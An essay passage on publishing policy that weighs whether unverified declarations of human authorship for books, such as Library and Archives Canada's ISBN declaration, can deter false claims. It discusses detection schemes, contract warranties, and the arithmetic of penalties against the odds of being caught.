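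Rasenberger is right that much of the economy runs on promises that nobody checks in advance. Publishing has always worked that way. Editors, as To Vima points out, take the author's word that a book is accurate and original. But plagiarism usually leaves an earlier text that somebody can find and compare with the copy, and the person who wrote it has a reason to complain. Journalists caught Orélien's early borrowings this way. A chapter that a chatbot wrote for one customer has no published original to compare it with and no injured author to complain.

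The Canadian union faces the same criticism. In The Book (and Bird) Room's *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), John Degen, who worked on the label at the union, writes that one of the first questions he was asked was how the union would verify that the label was used honestly. He thinks critics are fixated on absolute proof, and he dislikes the trend of feeding other people's books into detectors to catch them out. His complaint is fair about some of the accusers, but it doesn't answer Friedman, who accepts that certainty is impossible and asks for some independent check.

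Other schemes check how books were written. Verify My Writing, which Friedman describes, runs the text through Pangram and offers a seal if it scores at least 95 out of 100 for human writing. Publishers Weekly reports that Books by People, a British start-up, certifies publishers by combining text analysis with human evaluation and a review of how they edit. It began with four small British presses. Because it reviews how publishers work, its certification doesn't depend only on a score. But it requires a publisher with an editorial process, so it can't do much for readers who want to know about a self-published book.

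### Whether an unchecked declaration binds only the honest

Avis argues that a declaration that nothing enforces constrains only people who would have told the truth anyway. The Canadian Authors Association raised a similar concern when it asked how LAC would verify declarations. An opinion piece in The Spectator Australia argues that self-declared badges help dishonest people, who can label an AI-written book as human-written.

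That last point is a good objection to a logo but hardly applies to LAC's ISBN declaration. Readers never see the declaration, and most don't know it exists. Nobody who sees the ISBN on the Halifax man's paperback concludes from it that a person must have written the book.

Avis's argument is harder to answer, but it overlooks what happens after a false declaration. Suppose LAC learns in 2028 that a chatbot wrote a publisher's whole list. If the publisher signed a declaration, it has broken its promise to give LAC accurate information and can't say that nobody asked. LAC would still have to prove who wrote the books, but it wouldn't have to argue about whether the publisher had done anything wrong. Contract warranties similarly rarely stop anyone from signing, but they matter when something goes wrong.

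A declaration can also tell honest people what the rule is. The literary agent Amanda Annis told To Vima that there is "just so much gray area", and an author who wants to behave well needs to know what her publisher or LAC expects. If she reads that AI may do little more than brainstorm and check grammar, she may decide not to let a chatbot draft a chapter. She was honest already, as Avis would say, but honesty wouldn't have stopped her from using the chatbot if she had thought it was allowed.

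LAC gets less of this benefit than it could, because it doesn't define "primarily" and puts the statement on a page about ISBNs, which a publisher's office manager is more likely to read than its authors are. A contract is a better place for such a rule, because the author has to sign the contract and can ask what the rule means.

How truthfully people answer also depends on whether the truth puts them at a disadvantage. Avis reports that France's new Prix Pascal is open to unpublished fiction written with AI, and that entrants submit a technical dossier on their use of AI before the jury judges the manuscript. Entrants therefore gain nothing by hiding it, but a publisher who tells LAC about using AI may get fewer ISBNs.

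### How large a penalty would have to be

Declarations can deter dishonest people if lying would lose them money on average. Suppose a false declaration is worth $50 to the man in Halifax, and LAC has a 1% chance of catching him. A $1,000 penalty would cost him $10 on average, leaving him $40 ahead. To deter him, the penalty has to exceed $5,000, which is the gain divided by the chance of getting caught. If that chance were 10%, a penalty over $500 would be enough.

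The heaviest penalty LAC mentions is the loss of his account, which would hurt him very little. He already has the two ISBNs he wanted, and Amazon will give him a free one for his next paperback. Even if he valued the account at $300, roughly the price of ten American ISBNs, LAC would have to catch more than one in six false declarations to deter him.

The same penalty is much heavier for a traditional publisher. One that brings out 200 titles a year in two formats needs 400 ISBNs and couldn't simply buy replacements. Without them, chains and wholesalers would have no practical way to order its new books, so it has a strong reason not to lie for $50. The threat has less effect on the companies flooding Kobo, because they don't have a long future in publishing to protect.

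If an operation published 500 AI-written titles a year and each ran a separate 1% risk of being caught, its chance of getting all 500 past Library and Archives Canada (LAC) would be under 1%. But on average LAC would catch it only at about the hundredth title, after it had gained around $5,000. It could then move to Amazon, or break LAC's terms again by opening an account in someone else's name.

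Damage to an author's reputation can be a larger penalty than anything in a contract. Boréal won't publish any more of Orélien's books, The Turtle Island News reports. Jerry Falade's crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* attracted a US$2 million offer at auction before his agent withdrew the book over accusations of AI use, according to Bernoff. Falade denies using AI to write it.

A novelist who expects to earn $200,000 from her future books would lose $2,000 on average by taking a 1% risk of forfeiting it all. That should stop her from secretly using a chatbot to save $50 worth of work. But if the chatbot saved her a year's work worth $40,000, lying would be a bad bet only if the risk exceeded 20%. The risk may well be that high for a famous novelist, since strangers now test prize-winning books for fun. Somebody who publishes under twenty pen names, however, can drop one and carry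 on with the others.

Heavy penalties also fall on people who told the truth. Many authors fear a wrongful accusation from an editor, a reader or a faulty detector, according to the Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026). If LAC caught 1% of liars but also wrongly penalised 0.5% of honest authors, lying would raise a person's risk of being penalised by only half a percentage point. The penalty would then have to exceed $10,000 to outweigh the same $50 gain, and at that level honest authors would lose an average of $50 each. LAC could reduce such mistakes by reviewing an author's drafts before suspending an account, but this would take staff time.
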